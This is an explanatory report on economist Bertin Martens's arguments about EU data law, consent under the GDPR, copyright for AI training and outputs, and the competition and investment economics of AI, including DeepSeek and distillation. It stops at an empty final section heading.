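# Bertin Martens on the economics of data, AI and the EU AI Act

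## Who is Bertin Martens, and why does he think EU law wastes data?

Bertin Martens is an economist who works on digital markets and the EU laws that govern them. He is a senior fellow at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels, and a non-resident research fellow at the Tilburg Law and Economics Centre in the Netherlands. He joined Bruegel in May 2022, according to *Bertin Martens*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Before that he worked for the European Commission, the EU's executive. His Bruegel staff page, *Bertin Martens*, lists him as deputy chief economist for trade and then as leader of the digital economy research programme at the Joint Research Centre in Seville, the Commission's science service. He has a doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, with a thesis on "the cognitive mechanics of economic development and institutional change", according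 to CLEA's *Bertin Martens*.

The EU has passed a lot of data law since it adopted the GDPR (the General Data Protection Regulation, which governs the use of personal data) in 2016. Martens credits most of it with opening up data that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. But he argues that the same laws then give somebody a veto or a right to charge, or impose a lot of paperwork, so much of the value goes unused. He was already working on the subject in Seville, in a 2018 paper on data access and machine learning and a 2020 paper on data sharing between businesses.

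### Why data are not like land

Exclusive ownership suits physical things. A field can carry wheat or houses but not both, so somebody has to decide, and a clear owner saves a fight. Data are a non-rival good: one party can use them without leaving less for anyone else. Martens (2025), in *Using data as a production factor*, builds his case on that difference. The records a car generates for its maker can also serve a garage or a navigation company. Separate datasets can also be worth more together than apart, and economists call this extra value economies of scope in data. One phone crawling along a motorway may mean a cautious driver; ten thousand of them mean a traffic jam. (Martens uses the term for the gains from simple reuse as well.)

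Whoever controls the data often cannot capture this extra value, and so has no reason to release it. In an invented example, a car maker's repair data would be worth €30 million a year to independent garages, but sharing it would cost the maker €15 million in repair business. Sharing would leave the two sides €15 million better off in total, yet a maker with an exclusive right to the data will refuse to share it for nothing. The garages could pay for the data, since any price between €15 million and €30 million would benefit both sides.

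Martens thinks that many such deals never happen. A seller cannot display data the way a shop displays goods, and nobody knows in advance how much a dataset will add to a finished service. The seller may also fear that the buyer will use the data against it, and bargaining is even harder when one firm is much stronger than the other. Data pools are harder to arrange than these deals because many contributors have to agree on formats, access and how to split the proceeds. He allows for exceptions such as Google Maps, which combines location data from drivers and businesses because advertising pays for the work and drivers get free navigation in return.

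Unlike inventions, most data come from an interaction between at least two parties, such as a farmer and the company that built the tractor. Martens calls these co-generated data. Giving one party an exclusive right shuts out another that did as much to produce them, so he wants the EU to reject data ownership outright and treat co-generated data as a commons.

In *Are new EU data market regulations coherent and efficient?*, Martens (2023) accepts that forcing firms to share data for free can discourage them from collecting it, unless the data is a by-product of something customers already pay for. Much of his argument depends on this exception.

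### Who decides what happens to a tractor's data?

A farmer may want a large farm-software company to use the data a tractor records about where it drives and how much it harvests. Two EU schemes have opposite rules on who controls the transfer of that data, and Martens prefers the rule in a third scheme, which the EU wrote for hospitals.

The Data Act, the EU regulation on access to data from connected devices, has applied since September 2025. It gives the farmer the raw data free of charge, but the software company has to pay. The tractor maker may charge businesses that receive the data for its fixed and variable costs, plus a profit margin unless they are small or medium-sized. The price has to be "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", a standard from patent licensing that Martens doubts economists know how to calculate. He argues that the software company will pass the charge on,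 so the farmer pays for the same data twice, once in the price of the tractor and again in the software bill.

Martens has other objections to the law. It gives access only to raw data, which he compares to Microsoft keeping an exclusive right over whatever Excel calculates from a user's own numbers. It bars anyone from using the data to design a competing tractor. It also bars the maker from passing the data to a gatekeeper, even at the farmer's request. Gatekeepers are platform companies that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's conduct rules for the largest platforms, because businesses depend on them to reach users. The same ban stops the owner of a smart oven from having its maker send cloud data to an Android phone, although the owner can move data stored on the oven itself anywhere.

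The extent of the harm from these rules is still mostly theoretical, because Martens wrote his main critiques before the Data Act applied. His one figure comes from car repair, where manufacturers can charge independent garages for maintenance data. A 2019 report for FIA Region I found that these charges raised the garages' maintenance costs by at least 6 percent. FIA Region I represents motoring clubs, whose members want cheap repairs, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

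The planned Common European Agricultural Data Space, which farmers' organisations designed, would give farmers rather than tractor makers the exclusive right to set the price and conditions of data sharing. In December 2025 Martens pointed out in Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* that this contradicts the Data Act. He does not welcome the change, because it would transfer the veto over sharing from the maker to the farmer instead of removing it. The plan would also keep the new data apart from the masses of farm data the EU already holds from its agricultural subsidy system. A farmer may still have good reasons to want the veto, since a grain buyer who has seen the farm's yield figures can negotiate from a stronger position. Martens's framework allows for that kind of loss, but weighs it against the gains to everyone else.

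His preferred model is the European Health Data Space, a regulation on medical records. In 2023 he called the proposal close to ideal. It would let patients have six kinds of record, including prescriptions, laboratory results and medical images, transferred between healthcare providers in real time. Hospitals and other providers would also have to supply data to national pools for research. Recipients would pay only the cost of access and processing, so whoever made a discovery would keep the gains from it. Researchers would have to publish within 18 months, and nobody could use the pools to set insurance premiums or to advertise.

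Martens prefers this regime mainly because free sharing should hardly reduce the amount of data produced. Patients and insurers have already paid for the blood test, and a doctor will not order fewer tests because somebody else reads the results. The regulation also creates data pools, unlike the Data Act.

The argument applies fairly well to the tractor. The sensors help sell the machine, and the buyer has paid for them. In January 2023 Martens had already concluded that legal rights over data should end at the point of sale, much as a publisher loses control of a copy of a book once someone buys it. He didn't expect this to reduce investment. That seems plausible for sensors a maker would install anyway, but a maker that can no longer charge for data can raise the price of the tractor. Farmers who never share data would then help pay for those who do.

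The argument applies less well where extra data cost money. Martens says modern cars collect thousands of data points, but manufacturers see business value in only a few hundred. Sending the rest to a server is expensive. He presents this as a weakness of the Data Act, but free sharing would not fix it, because a manufacturer that earns nothing from the extra data has no reason to retrieve them. He acknowledges that the health regulation has the same gap. Hospitals might have to invest heavily to supply digitised surgery data, and the proposal would not reward them for it.

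Some firms sell only data. A company that flies drones over fields and sells the maps would lose its business if it had to give the maps away. Martens's test protects that company, because its data are not a by-product. But the test makes the health regulation a less general template than he suggests when he recommends it for many other industries. Someone would have to decide which data are by-products in each sector, and every firm would have a motive to claim that its data were expensive to produce.

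The DMA obliges Google to share search queries and clicks with competing search engines, but they do not have to share their own data in return. Search engines learn from clicks, and most queries are rare, so they need a large pool of data. Martens argues that if users move to the competitors, Google's pool will shrink, the data it shares will get worse, and every search engine will answer rare queries less well. He would require all search engines, whatever their size, to share data with each other. This is the clearest case in his work of economies of scope conflicting with competition, and he tries to preserve both.

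### Is consent a fiction?

Personal data raise a harder problem, because the other party to the transaction can lose privacy as well as money. In early 2025 Martens wrote fairly favourably about the GDPR. It lets people take their data to a competing service, which he regards as good for competition. But in practice, he wrote, companies can take up to three months to hand the data over, by which time the data have lost much of their value, and people do not read the consent notices on websites. He suggested standard, machine-readable notices, so that people could delegate the task to a specialist service.

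By August 2026 he had gone further, calling consent banners "a legal and technical fiction" in Bruegel Working Paper 23/2026, as Eunews reported in *GDPR data consent is “fiction”, according to a Bruegel study* (2026). He argues that the GDPR requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous but sets no technical standard for the tools that collect it, so publishers and advertisers design banners that wear people down, and very few banners comply in full. Full compliance would not solve the problem, in his view, because companies combine and analyse personal data in ways that individuals cannot foresee, so even an honest notice cannot tell people whether sharing their data will leave them better or worse off.

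Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025) cites a study of the 10,000 most popular European websites, which found that fewer than 15 percent had a fully compliant consent banner. It also cites the economists Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, who found that many people have nuanced preferences and that all-or-nothing buttons push them into sharing either more or less data than they would like. Those people would do better if they could set their preferences once, for all websites.

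His evidence on social cost is more mixed. Martens points to research finding that the GDPR reduced investment in digital services, concentrated data in the largest firms and raised prices. He concedes that the overall effect on welfare is still in dispute. In 2025 he explained that most of the studies count the services that disappeared without assessing whether consumers were better off with them. Losing an app that made its money by selling users' location data, for example, does little harm. Nobody has found a credible way to put a value on privacy, so its benefits can't be compared directly with the economic losses. In *Privacy that powers the European data economy*, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, promotes a study with the opposite emphasis, which presents strong enforcement of the GDPR as an asset for companies.

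Defenders of consent tend to accept the first half of his charge but dispute what follows. Dunkel (2026), in *GDPR Doesn't Need Weakening. It Needs Enforcing*, blames regulators for ignoring violations. That would explain the low rate of compliance, and better enforcement might well fix that, but it would not solve the problem of unforeseeable consequences. Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, are harder to answer. They agree that today's consent is an illusion and propose a stricter legal standard that would require companies to produce reliable evidence that a person had understood the terms that matter. Companies already do something similar when they quiz their staff at the end of an online ethics course, and Frischmann and Rajtmajer report preliminary experiments that support their proposal.

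A quiz of that kind could show that someone knows a hospital app will sell data to an insurer, but it could hardly show that they know what the insurer will infer after combining the data with many other sources, which is Martens's point. It would also take time, and people already have too little patience for a single click. The standard looks workable for a few important decisions, but not for everyday browsing.

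Martens's remedy is an AI agent that deals with websites on the user's behalf. He thinks such agents could shift bargaining power, so that services would have to compete on quality instead of on capturing attention for advertisers, provided the agents are truly neutral and free of commercial influence. Evidence from the nearest existing market is not very reassuring about neutrality. That market is made up of consent-management platforms, the outside firms that run consent banners for websites. Zac and Bechtold (2026), in *Markets for Consent*, followed 32,899 websites in 12 European countries for eight months. Sites that used a platform processed less personal data and committed fewer privacy violations on average, so the platforms may do some good, though more careful sites may also be likelier to hire one. Manipulative designs were about as common on these sites as on others. Platforms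 that tracked people aggressively and had ties to advertising technology firms were over-represented among those with larger market shares. Users would choose their own agents, whereas websites choose these platforms. That might change the outcome, but not if the agent came free with a browser or phone from a company that sells advertising.

In another Bruegel paper, *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) take a different route and propose a regulated market. They think Europe is stuck between letting platforms take what they like and making sharing so difficult that it amounts to a ban. They say gatekeepers now capture almost all the value of personal data, while users give up even medical details without meaningful consent or payment. A short Bruegel version of the proposal explains that if the default setting did not share everything,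 platforms would have to offer users more of the advertising surplus to get more data.

This is hard to reconcile with what Martens wrote a year earlier. He described three ways to divide the gains from data: leave them with whoever reuses the data, let the data holder charge a monopoly price (as he thinks the Data Act, the farm data plan and the copyright rules for AI training do), or regulate the price. He concluded that only the first fits the EU's stated aim of maximising innovation. Paying users would make reuse more expensive. His doubts about informed consent also apply to a sale, because people who cannot tell how sharing their data will affect them don't know what price to ask. But his preferred option, leaving the gains with reusers, is least attractive in this market, where the biggest reusers are the gatekeepers. On innovation, his colleagues reply that smaller rivals need data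 too, and would find it easier to grow in a well-regulated data market than under either extreme.

### What has become of the digital omnibus?

The Commission could have addressed some of this in the digital omnibus, its proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend EU data law (a companion bill covers the AI Act). On industrial data, the omnibus would repeal four smaller laws and move parts of them into the Data Act. Martens approved of this consolidation, but noted that it would keep the manufacturers' right to charge and the ban on competing uses. He also noted that data pools outside health would remain voluntary, which he expected to leave them short of data.

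The Commission was bolder on consent. It listed low-risk uses of data that would no longer need consent, and barred websites from asking again for six months after a refusal. Article 88b would have let people set their preferences once, in the browser, and required websites to respect that signal. Martens praised the browser signals, but in his 2026 paper he stressed that they make consent easier without making it better informed. He objected to an exemption for media companies, which would have let them keep showing banners and collecting advertising data.

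The EU's data protection authorities strongly welcomed the signals in a joint opinion in February 2026, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 18 Feb* (2026). BEUC cautiously welcomed them in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) shared some of the aims but wanted the rules to stay in the separate ePrivacy framework, which protects people's devices as well as their data.

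The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed them anyway by striking out Article 88b on 18 June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*). Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributed the change to intensive lobbying and named Germany and Google in the headline. In September, while the European Parliament had yet to act, 19 organisations asked for the article to be restored.

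A compromise text from the Irish Presidency of the Council, dated 3 September and leaked later that month, contains a clause that would let companies treat developing or running an AI system as a legitimate interest. Dunkel takes this to mean that AI uses would need no consent. The clause appears to go well beyond the measure Martens had called overdue in December, which concerned training on publicly available social media posts and let people opt out. If both changes survive the negotiations with Parliament, companies will have more freedom to use personal data for AI, and people will still have to click on the banners.

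## Should AI developers have to pay for copyrighted training data?

To train a model on a newspaper's archive, an AI developer has to copy the articles, and EU copyright law normally requires the owner's permission for copying. The 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, defined as automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, correlations and other information. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for this purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Commercial developers need a licence to use works that have been opted out. Scientific research has a separate exception, with no opt-out. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI Act confirmed that these rules cover the training of AI models.

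### The case against the opt-out

Martens would abolish the opt-out. He made his case in 2024 in a Bruegel newsletter summarising a longer working paper, *Why should EU copyright protection be reduced to realise the innovation benefits*, and in an interview with AI lab, *The Economics of GenAI & Copyright*. He argues that a novel takes a long time to write but little effort to copy, so without copyright, free riders would undercut the author and fewer people would write novels. An exclusive right prevents this, but it also stops some people from reading the work and some later creators from using it. He concludes that copyright should go only as far as it encourages new work.

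Martens then argues that training does not reduce sales to consumers. Readers do not cancel a newspaper subscription because an AI model was trained on its back issues. If the publisher loses no readers, it has the same reasons to produce articles as before, and a licence fee pays it for work it would have done anyway. Martens calls such a payment a windfall profit.

He thinks the fee also does harm. He said in the interview that the most advanced models were already running out of high-quality human text, and that licensing would reduce the supply further. Large technology companies can afford to negotiate and pay, but start-ups can't. Any price is also arbitrary, because there is no objective revenue figure to base it on.

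Suppose, using invented figures, that a publisher spends €1 million a year on its articles and earns €1.2 million from readers. Training on the articles is worth €100,000 to a large AI company and €20,000 to a start-up. The publisher opts out and asks €60,000 for a licence. The large company pays and the start-up goes without. The publisher is €60,000 richer but produces no more articles, and society loses the €20,000 of value the start-up would have created. A discount for start-ups would avoid that loss, but it would not help with small websites. If 10 million bloggers opt out, each blog is worth €5 to a developer, and each contract costs €50 to arrange, no one signs a contract, so the bloggers earn nothing and the developer loses data worth €50 million.

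### Copyright on what AI produces

Martens also opposes copyright on AI outputs, for a different reason. Copyright protects an expensive original from cheap copies. Generating a new picture costs about as little as copying an old one, so piracy saves little and there is hardly any investment to protect. He makes an exception for prompts, since designing a good set of them can take a lot of human labour. Where a person and a machine have contributed to the same work, he expects the copyright on the human part to protect the whole in practice.

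This works well for a picture made from a one-line prompt but less well for a film that somebody has spent months assembling from generated clips, although his exception for human labour would partly cover such a film. In their 2025 primer, Cooper, Martens, Christian Peukert and Volker Stocker are more open on the point and ask why the law should exclude AI-generated works if they cost a significant amount to make and allow new kinds of media.

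Courts have mostly asked whether a human was the author. A Beijing court protected an image in 2023 because the user had prompted and refined it extensively, while a Czech court refused to protect one made with the image generator Dall-E. The US Copyright Office does not regard prompting alone as enough. Protection seems to be worth money. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, cite a study in which prices for AI art projects on freelance platforms fell by about 32 percent after a US court ruled that such art could not be copyrighted. But this would count against Martens only if people also made less AI art, which lower prices do not show.

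### From abolition to "muddling through"

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. A code of practice sets out how. In *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright problem* (Bruegel, March 2025), Martens accepted two measures in the code's third draft: models should not reproduce protected works in their answers, and developers should train only on material they have accessed lawfully.

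Martens objected to the duty to respect machine-readable opt-outs. Rights holders used many different, largely unstandardised signals, and by his figures they had withdrawn 25 to 30 percent of all online content. The draft also told developers to make sure that opting out did not make a site harder to find through search engines. A company that runs both a search engine and an AI model would then have to collect a page for search but keep it away from the model, so people could still learn from the page themselves, but not with an AI model's help.

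Rights holders disliked the same draft for the opposite reason. Fortune (2025) reported that groups representing film producers, publishers, record companies and journalists said they would rather have no code at all. Speaking to Euronews (2025), the ABBA songwriter Björn Ulvaeus called the claim that AI requires weaker copyright "false and dangerous".

The final code, published in July 2025, came with softer reporting rules. Developers had to list only the most relevant websites they had scraped, so they could leave out small publishers, whose licences would often cost more to arrange than they earned. In September, Martens wrote in Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) that most major developers had signed the code because of the softer rules, but he worried that training data would become more biased against Europe's smaller languages.

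By then his position had changed. In 2024 he had called for early action to eliminate the opt-out, or at least to weaken it in the guidance on the AI Act. Now he expected reform to take years and thought it might produce even stricter rules, so "muddling through" might be the only feasible course for the time being. He also thought copyrighted training data were becoming less important, because newer reasoning models learn more from synthetic data, often extracted from other models. That weakens his case against the opt-out a little, because the opt-out does less damage if human works matter less for training.

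He was now more concerned with retrieval, where a chatbot fetches web pages to answer a question. For the longer term he proposed borrowing from patent law, which lets anyone read a patent and build on it but lets only the holder reproduce the invention commercially. AI models could learn from anything they can legally access, including pages they retrieve live, and the law would control only how closely their answers resembled the originals.

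The November 2025 primer goes further in the other direction. It distinguishes the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones, and warns that the flow is slowing. Publishers are putting up paywalls and signing exclusive deals with AI companies, and people who fear that others will reuse their work without permission may stop contributing. This is a significant concession, because in 2024 Martens had treated AI training as no threat to the incentive to create, though the primer has four authors and may not reflect his own view on every point.

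### Does AI displace human work?

In the illustration, the licence fee was a windfall because the publisher still earned €1.2 million from readers. If people start asking a chatbot for the news and that income drops to €950,000, it no longer covers the publisher's costs of €1 million. The articles then get written only if the publisher receives the €60,000 fee.

Martens's evidence that AI training doesn't harm copyright holders is weak. *The EU’s false sense of isolationism in AI and copyright* (Martens, 2025) cites a US judge who refused music companies an injunction against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because they had not shown how training on their lyrics could reduce the lyrics' value in licensing markets. But the companies' failure to prove harm early in one lawsuit doesn't establish that there is none.

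*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament by one of Martens's co-authors on the primer, collects evidence that AI displaces human work. Activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell markedly after the release of ChatGPT. Demand for freelance translation, writing and graphic design also fell. On one art platform, AI images crowded out some human artists, although buyers got more variety and better quality. Earlier research on digital piracy gives no clear guide. Some studies found that piracy displaced between 3.5 and 64 percent of sales, while others, including a 2016 paper that Martens co-wrote, found negligible effects.

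Martens can answer that these losses come from outputs, and that the law should deal with them there. That would address a chatbot that repeats an article almost word for word, but it wouldn't help a translator who loses work to a model that copies nobody's sentences, though copyright has never protected translators from rivals who learned by reading them. Peukert's study finds that creators produce less once they learn that developers are training AI on their works, which is harder for Martens to answer. In that case, training itself reduces the supply of new works, even if nobody loses a sale.

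Economic models help to show how much displacement matters. Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes one AI company, a very large number of creators and no way to negotiate licences in advance. Training on the creators' works makes the AI cheaper to build, but some of its customers can then get a work from the AI without buying it. If r is the average probability of such leakage and g measures how much the works reduce training costs, free training is better for society than full copyright when

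g > r² / (2(1 − r)).

When leakage rises from 10 to 50 percent, the threshold for g rises from about 0.006 to 0.25. Even then, under Gans's formulas, the works would have to cut the cost of building a given AI by only about 3 percent. So the model favours free training even when displacement is substantial, partly because "full copyright" here means that the company uses no protected works at all, so the model compares free use with a ban. The model also counts the works that people get from the AI without paying as a benefit to them.

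Gans's preferred solution is to let developers train on everything, then make them compensate creators whose losses exceed a set level. If the AI company can afford the damages, this produces better results than free training because creators keep more of their incentive to create. An earlier version by Gans also covers AI that relies on a few identifiable works, where the two sides can negotiate. In that case, copyright is better than free use. Retrieval can also rely on a few such works, which is a problem for Martens's proposal to make retrieval free as well.

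Yang and Zhang model creators who decide in each of two periods whether to work by hand, use AI or produce nothing. Only high-quality human work can improve the AI for the second period. A regulator sets the payment for training and the amount of copyright protection for AI outputs. Free training is best while developers still have plenty of older, unused work to draw on. Once that runs out, free training can backfire, because creators produce less human work and the next AI is worse as a result.

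Yang and Zhang give large language models as an example of the second situation. Martens also said these models were running out of good text, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that licensing would make the shortage worse. Synthetic data could ease the shortage, though according to the primer they depend on the quality of the real data behind them and cannot supply genuine novelty. One result does support Martens, which is that free training improves welfare even when data are scarce, provided AI outputs get little copyright protection. He wants them to get none, which strengthens his case for free training.

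Peukert compares four policies in a model that assumes AI needs a steady flow of new works to stay valuable and creators respond to the income they expect. The policies are free use, free use with an opt-out, voluntary licensing, and statutory licensing, under which developers may use every work but pay a royalty set by an independent authority. Statutory licensing is best under most of the assumptions Peukert tried. Free use with an opt-out, which resembles the current EU rule, is worst because it reduces the available data and raises no money for new works.

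So Peukert and Martens agree that the opt-out is a mistake. Statutory licensing would give developers all the access Martens wants, and the bloggers in the illustration could not withhold their posts. Martens objects that somebody would still have to set an overall price and work out what each contribution was worth, and that collecting societies in different countries would each propose their own rules. This is a serious practical problem, and Peukert accepts that high administrative costs could defeat the scheme. He also accepts that there is little data on how much new works add to the value of AI. Even a clumsy royalty may be worthwhile if they add a lot, but Martens is probably right that it would be a waste if they add little.

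### Where the law stands in late 2026

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has not yet ruled on AI training. Its first case on generative AI concerns a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, which sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles, but he answered them anyway. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concluded that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train without paying.

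Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also finds that such training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rights holders, which is close to Martens's main premise. But Szpunar leaves the opt-out in place. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that lists pages web crawlers should avoid, as a valid way to opt out.

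When a chatbot retrieves an article, Szpunar would let it report the facts. It could infringe the publisher's rights if it got around a paywall, or if it reused the wording so recognisably that readers no longer needed the original. Martens had wanted infringement to depend on outputs in roughly this way. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who are now deliberating.

Critics doubt that the opt-out gives publishers much power. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with AI companies, although the opinion assumes they can. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* argues that the opt-out does not give publishers leverage in licensing, partly because it still has no widely adopted standard. If so, Martens overestimated the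 windfall, and most publishers who opt out go unpaid.

Many developers also train their models outside Europe. The copyright scholar João Quintais argues in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) that the law of the country where training takes place governs it, even though the AI Act in effect requires developers to respect EU copyright to enter the EU market. Martens expects the EU to have to follow the US if American courts accept training as fair use, because developers would not retrain their models for Europe.

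US law is still unsettled. Cooper and colleagues recount that in 2025 two federal judges found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training. But the judge in the Meta case thought such training would generally be illegal and blamed the plaintiffs for making the wrong arguments. The judge in the Anthropic case held that the company had infringed copyright when it first downloaded the books, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement.

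European legislators have moved away from Martens's position. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and AI, and on 8 April the French Senate passed a bill under which courts would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work unless the provider proved otherwise, according to Jones Day's *Navigating Copyright in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). Parliament also favours reversing the burden of proof, and wants AI providers to pay the legal costs when they lose, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Martens had warned of a backlash much like this. The Commission is more cautious. In March the head of its copyright unit called it "premature" to say whether a new law was needed, according to LexisNexis' *EU copyright and AI* (2026).

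A second opinion from Szpunar, on a Belgian law about online platforms, is relevant to Peukert's proposal. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), EU law does not in principle prevent a country from separating the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it, but press publishers must remain free to refuse a use. A compulsory licence for AI training would remove that freedom, so it would probably need new EU legislation.

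## Will AI markets concentrate, and where can Europe compete?

Licence fees are one of several costs that keep small firms out of AI, and Martens does not think they are the largest. In Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), he finds obstacles at most stages of supply, from the inputs needed to build a model to reaching customers. The best models at the time were mostly closed, and very few firms could afford to train one, even though there were more than 500 notable models and about two-thirds of the large general-purpose ones were free for anyone to use.

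### Why start-ups team up with their rivals

Training is a fixed cost. A developer pays it before the first customer arrives, and the amount does not depend on how many users follow. Meta was reportedly building a computing system with 350,000 Nvidia processors at about $30,000 each, or more than $10 billion in total. Processors were also scarce. Unlike data, a processor can serve only one party at a time, and Martens could not think of a fair way to ration them. First come, first served would let one buyer take the whole supply and resell it, while quotas would require someone to decide how much each firm deserved. Good training text was also running short, and copyright fees made it more expensive.

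A start-up that overcomes these obstacles still needs customers. OpenAI found more than 100 million users within a year of launching ChatGPT, but few others can expect to do the same. Microsoft can put a model into office software that companies already pay for, and Meta can use one to sell more advertising.

AI start-ups make deals with large technology firms. The large firm supplies computing power and a route to customers, and in return gets early access to the start-up's models. Martens calls this "co-opetition", because the two firms cooperate on computing and distribution while competing with their own models. OpenAI's $13 billion agreement with Microsoft is an example. The start-up gets much of what a merger would bring but stays independent.

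Competition authorities in several countries have investigated such agreements. Some observers also saw Microsoft's 2024 hiring of staff from the start-up Inflection as a way around merger control. Martens wrote that the investigations had found no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing and had distracted attention from training costs. He would allow the agreements, and even mergers, unless they contain clauses that shut out competitors. He thought that if costs kept rising, even the largest firms might have to collaborate and share computing centres under agreed rules. That would be awkward for competition policy, because the only firms able to compete in developing the most advanced models would have become partners.

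Martens's evidence that costs would keep rising was too weak to support this conclusion. He saw "no signs yet of diminishing returns to scale" in a chart that plots training costs against computing power. The chart shows that more computing power costs more, but not how much it improves the models.

### Can the spending pay for itself?

Three months later, in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, Martens (2024) asked how long anyone could keep paying the rising cost of AI. The paper starts from the scaling law, an empirical finding that models improve when their size, training data and computing power increase together. The price of a computation halves about every two years, but developers buy so many more computations that the total cost still grows about 2.5-fold a year. Training a leading model cost around $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million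 in 2024. If the trend continued, it would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. The computing centre costs about ten times as much as a training run, although a firm can use it for several models.

The benefits arrive more slowly because firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before a new technology pays off. Productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Martens compares the costs and benefits in a break-even calculation. He assumes that digital firms make up a tenth of the economy and invest $1 trillion in AI, and that productivity in the other nine-tenths rises by 3 percent, which adds 2.7 percent to GDP. If the digital firms captured the whole gain, they would need an economy of $37 trillion to recover their money. If their customers kept half, the firms would need an economy of about $74 trillion, close to the combined GDP of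 all the advanced economies. He therefore calls a trillion-dollar investment a "credible choke-point".

This requires the investment to pay for itself within a year, which is harsh if the productivity gain lasts. But Martens relies on an estimate that AI chips lose their entire value in eight and a half months, so the firms would soon have to spend much of the money again. The forecasts he cites fall well short of 3 percent a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.5 percent over a decade, and Goldman Sachs expected nearly 10 percent, or about 1 percent a year. (The paper's abstract presents both as annual rates, but its main text does not.)

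Investment has so far followed the path that worried Martens. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. Martens projected $2.5 trillion across five firms for 2030, which would take growth of about 35 percent a year from the 2026 level. On his own figures, that sum is 7 percent of world investment and less than 2 percent of world GDP, not 7 percent of GDP as he wrote, so it is more feasible than he suggested. His extrapolation for 2035, at 160 percent of world GDP, is impossible, as he says.

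Whether these firms will recover their investment is still in dispute. Wachter and Wachter warn that they risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in proportion to their spending. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, sees rising costs and a growing price war as signs that an AI bubble has peaked, and argues that the boom could not last even without them, because AI will do disappointingly little for overall productivity. Productivity so far looks much like the early part of a J-curve. A review by ENS-PSL (May 2026) found gains of 14 to 40 percent on individual tasks but only limited and uneven effects in national statistics, with some early signs of a wider effect. Martens had thought an "AI winter", in which investment dries up, was possible but might not come soon, because no large firm wants to be the first to cut back and the US and China treat AI as an arms race.

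### What DeepSeek changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to make. US technology shares lost about a trillion dollars. Martens thought the markets had overreacted. In Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), he points out that the low reported cost covered only the last stage of training and left out the larger models R1 depended on. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that DeepSeek was about four times as efficient after adjusting for its weaker performance, which was in line with the existing trend. Amodei runs a competitor, but Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, also called the model more an optimisation of existing technology than a revolution.

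Martens changed his account of costs, though. In July 2024 he had seen no diminishing returns, but he now wrote that developers had run into them by the middle of that year, as they exhausted the supply of human text. They had since turned to worked examples, which set out a question, the reasoning and the answer. A small "student" model can learn from examples produced by a large "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek used 800,000 worked examples from its own models and those of other companies. Another team soon managed with 1,000 examples and seven hours of training.

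This lowers the cost of entry but makes it harder to recover the cost of training a large model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends €1 billion on training and that answering a million questions costs €1,000. If it has no close rival, it can charge €3,000 per million questions and recover the €1 billion after 500 billion questions. A competitor then distils a similar model for €10 million and charges €1,100 per million. If the first developer matches that price from the start, it needs 10 trillion questions to break even.

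Total spending on computing will not necessarily fall. Martens expected demand for computing centres to keep growing because reasoning models run for longer on each question and lower prices attract more users. The investment figures for 2025 and 2026 match his expectation.

Distillation leaves regulators with a dilemma, because student models need good teacher models, but nobody will train a teacher that everyone can copy for almost nothing. Martens concluded that developers need some protection, though less than before AI made innovation cheaper. He is more cautious here than on copyright, where he would give developers free use of other people's work. The difference is defensible because a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, but it is less defensible where a chatbot also competes with the newspapers it was trained on.

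### Should Europe chase the frontier?

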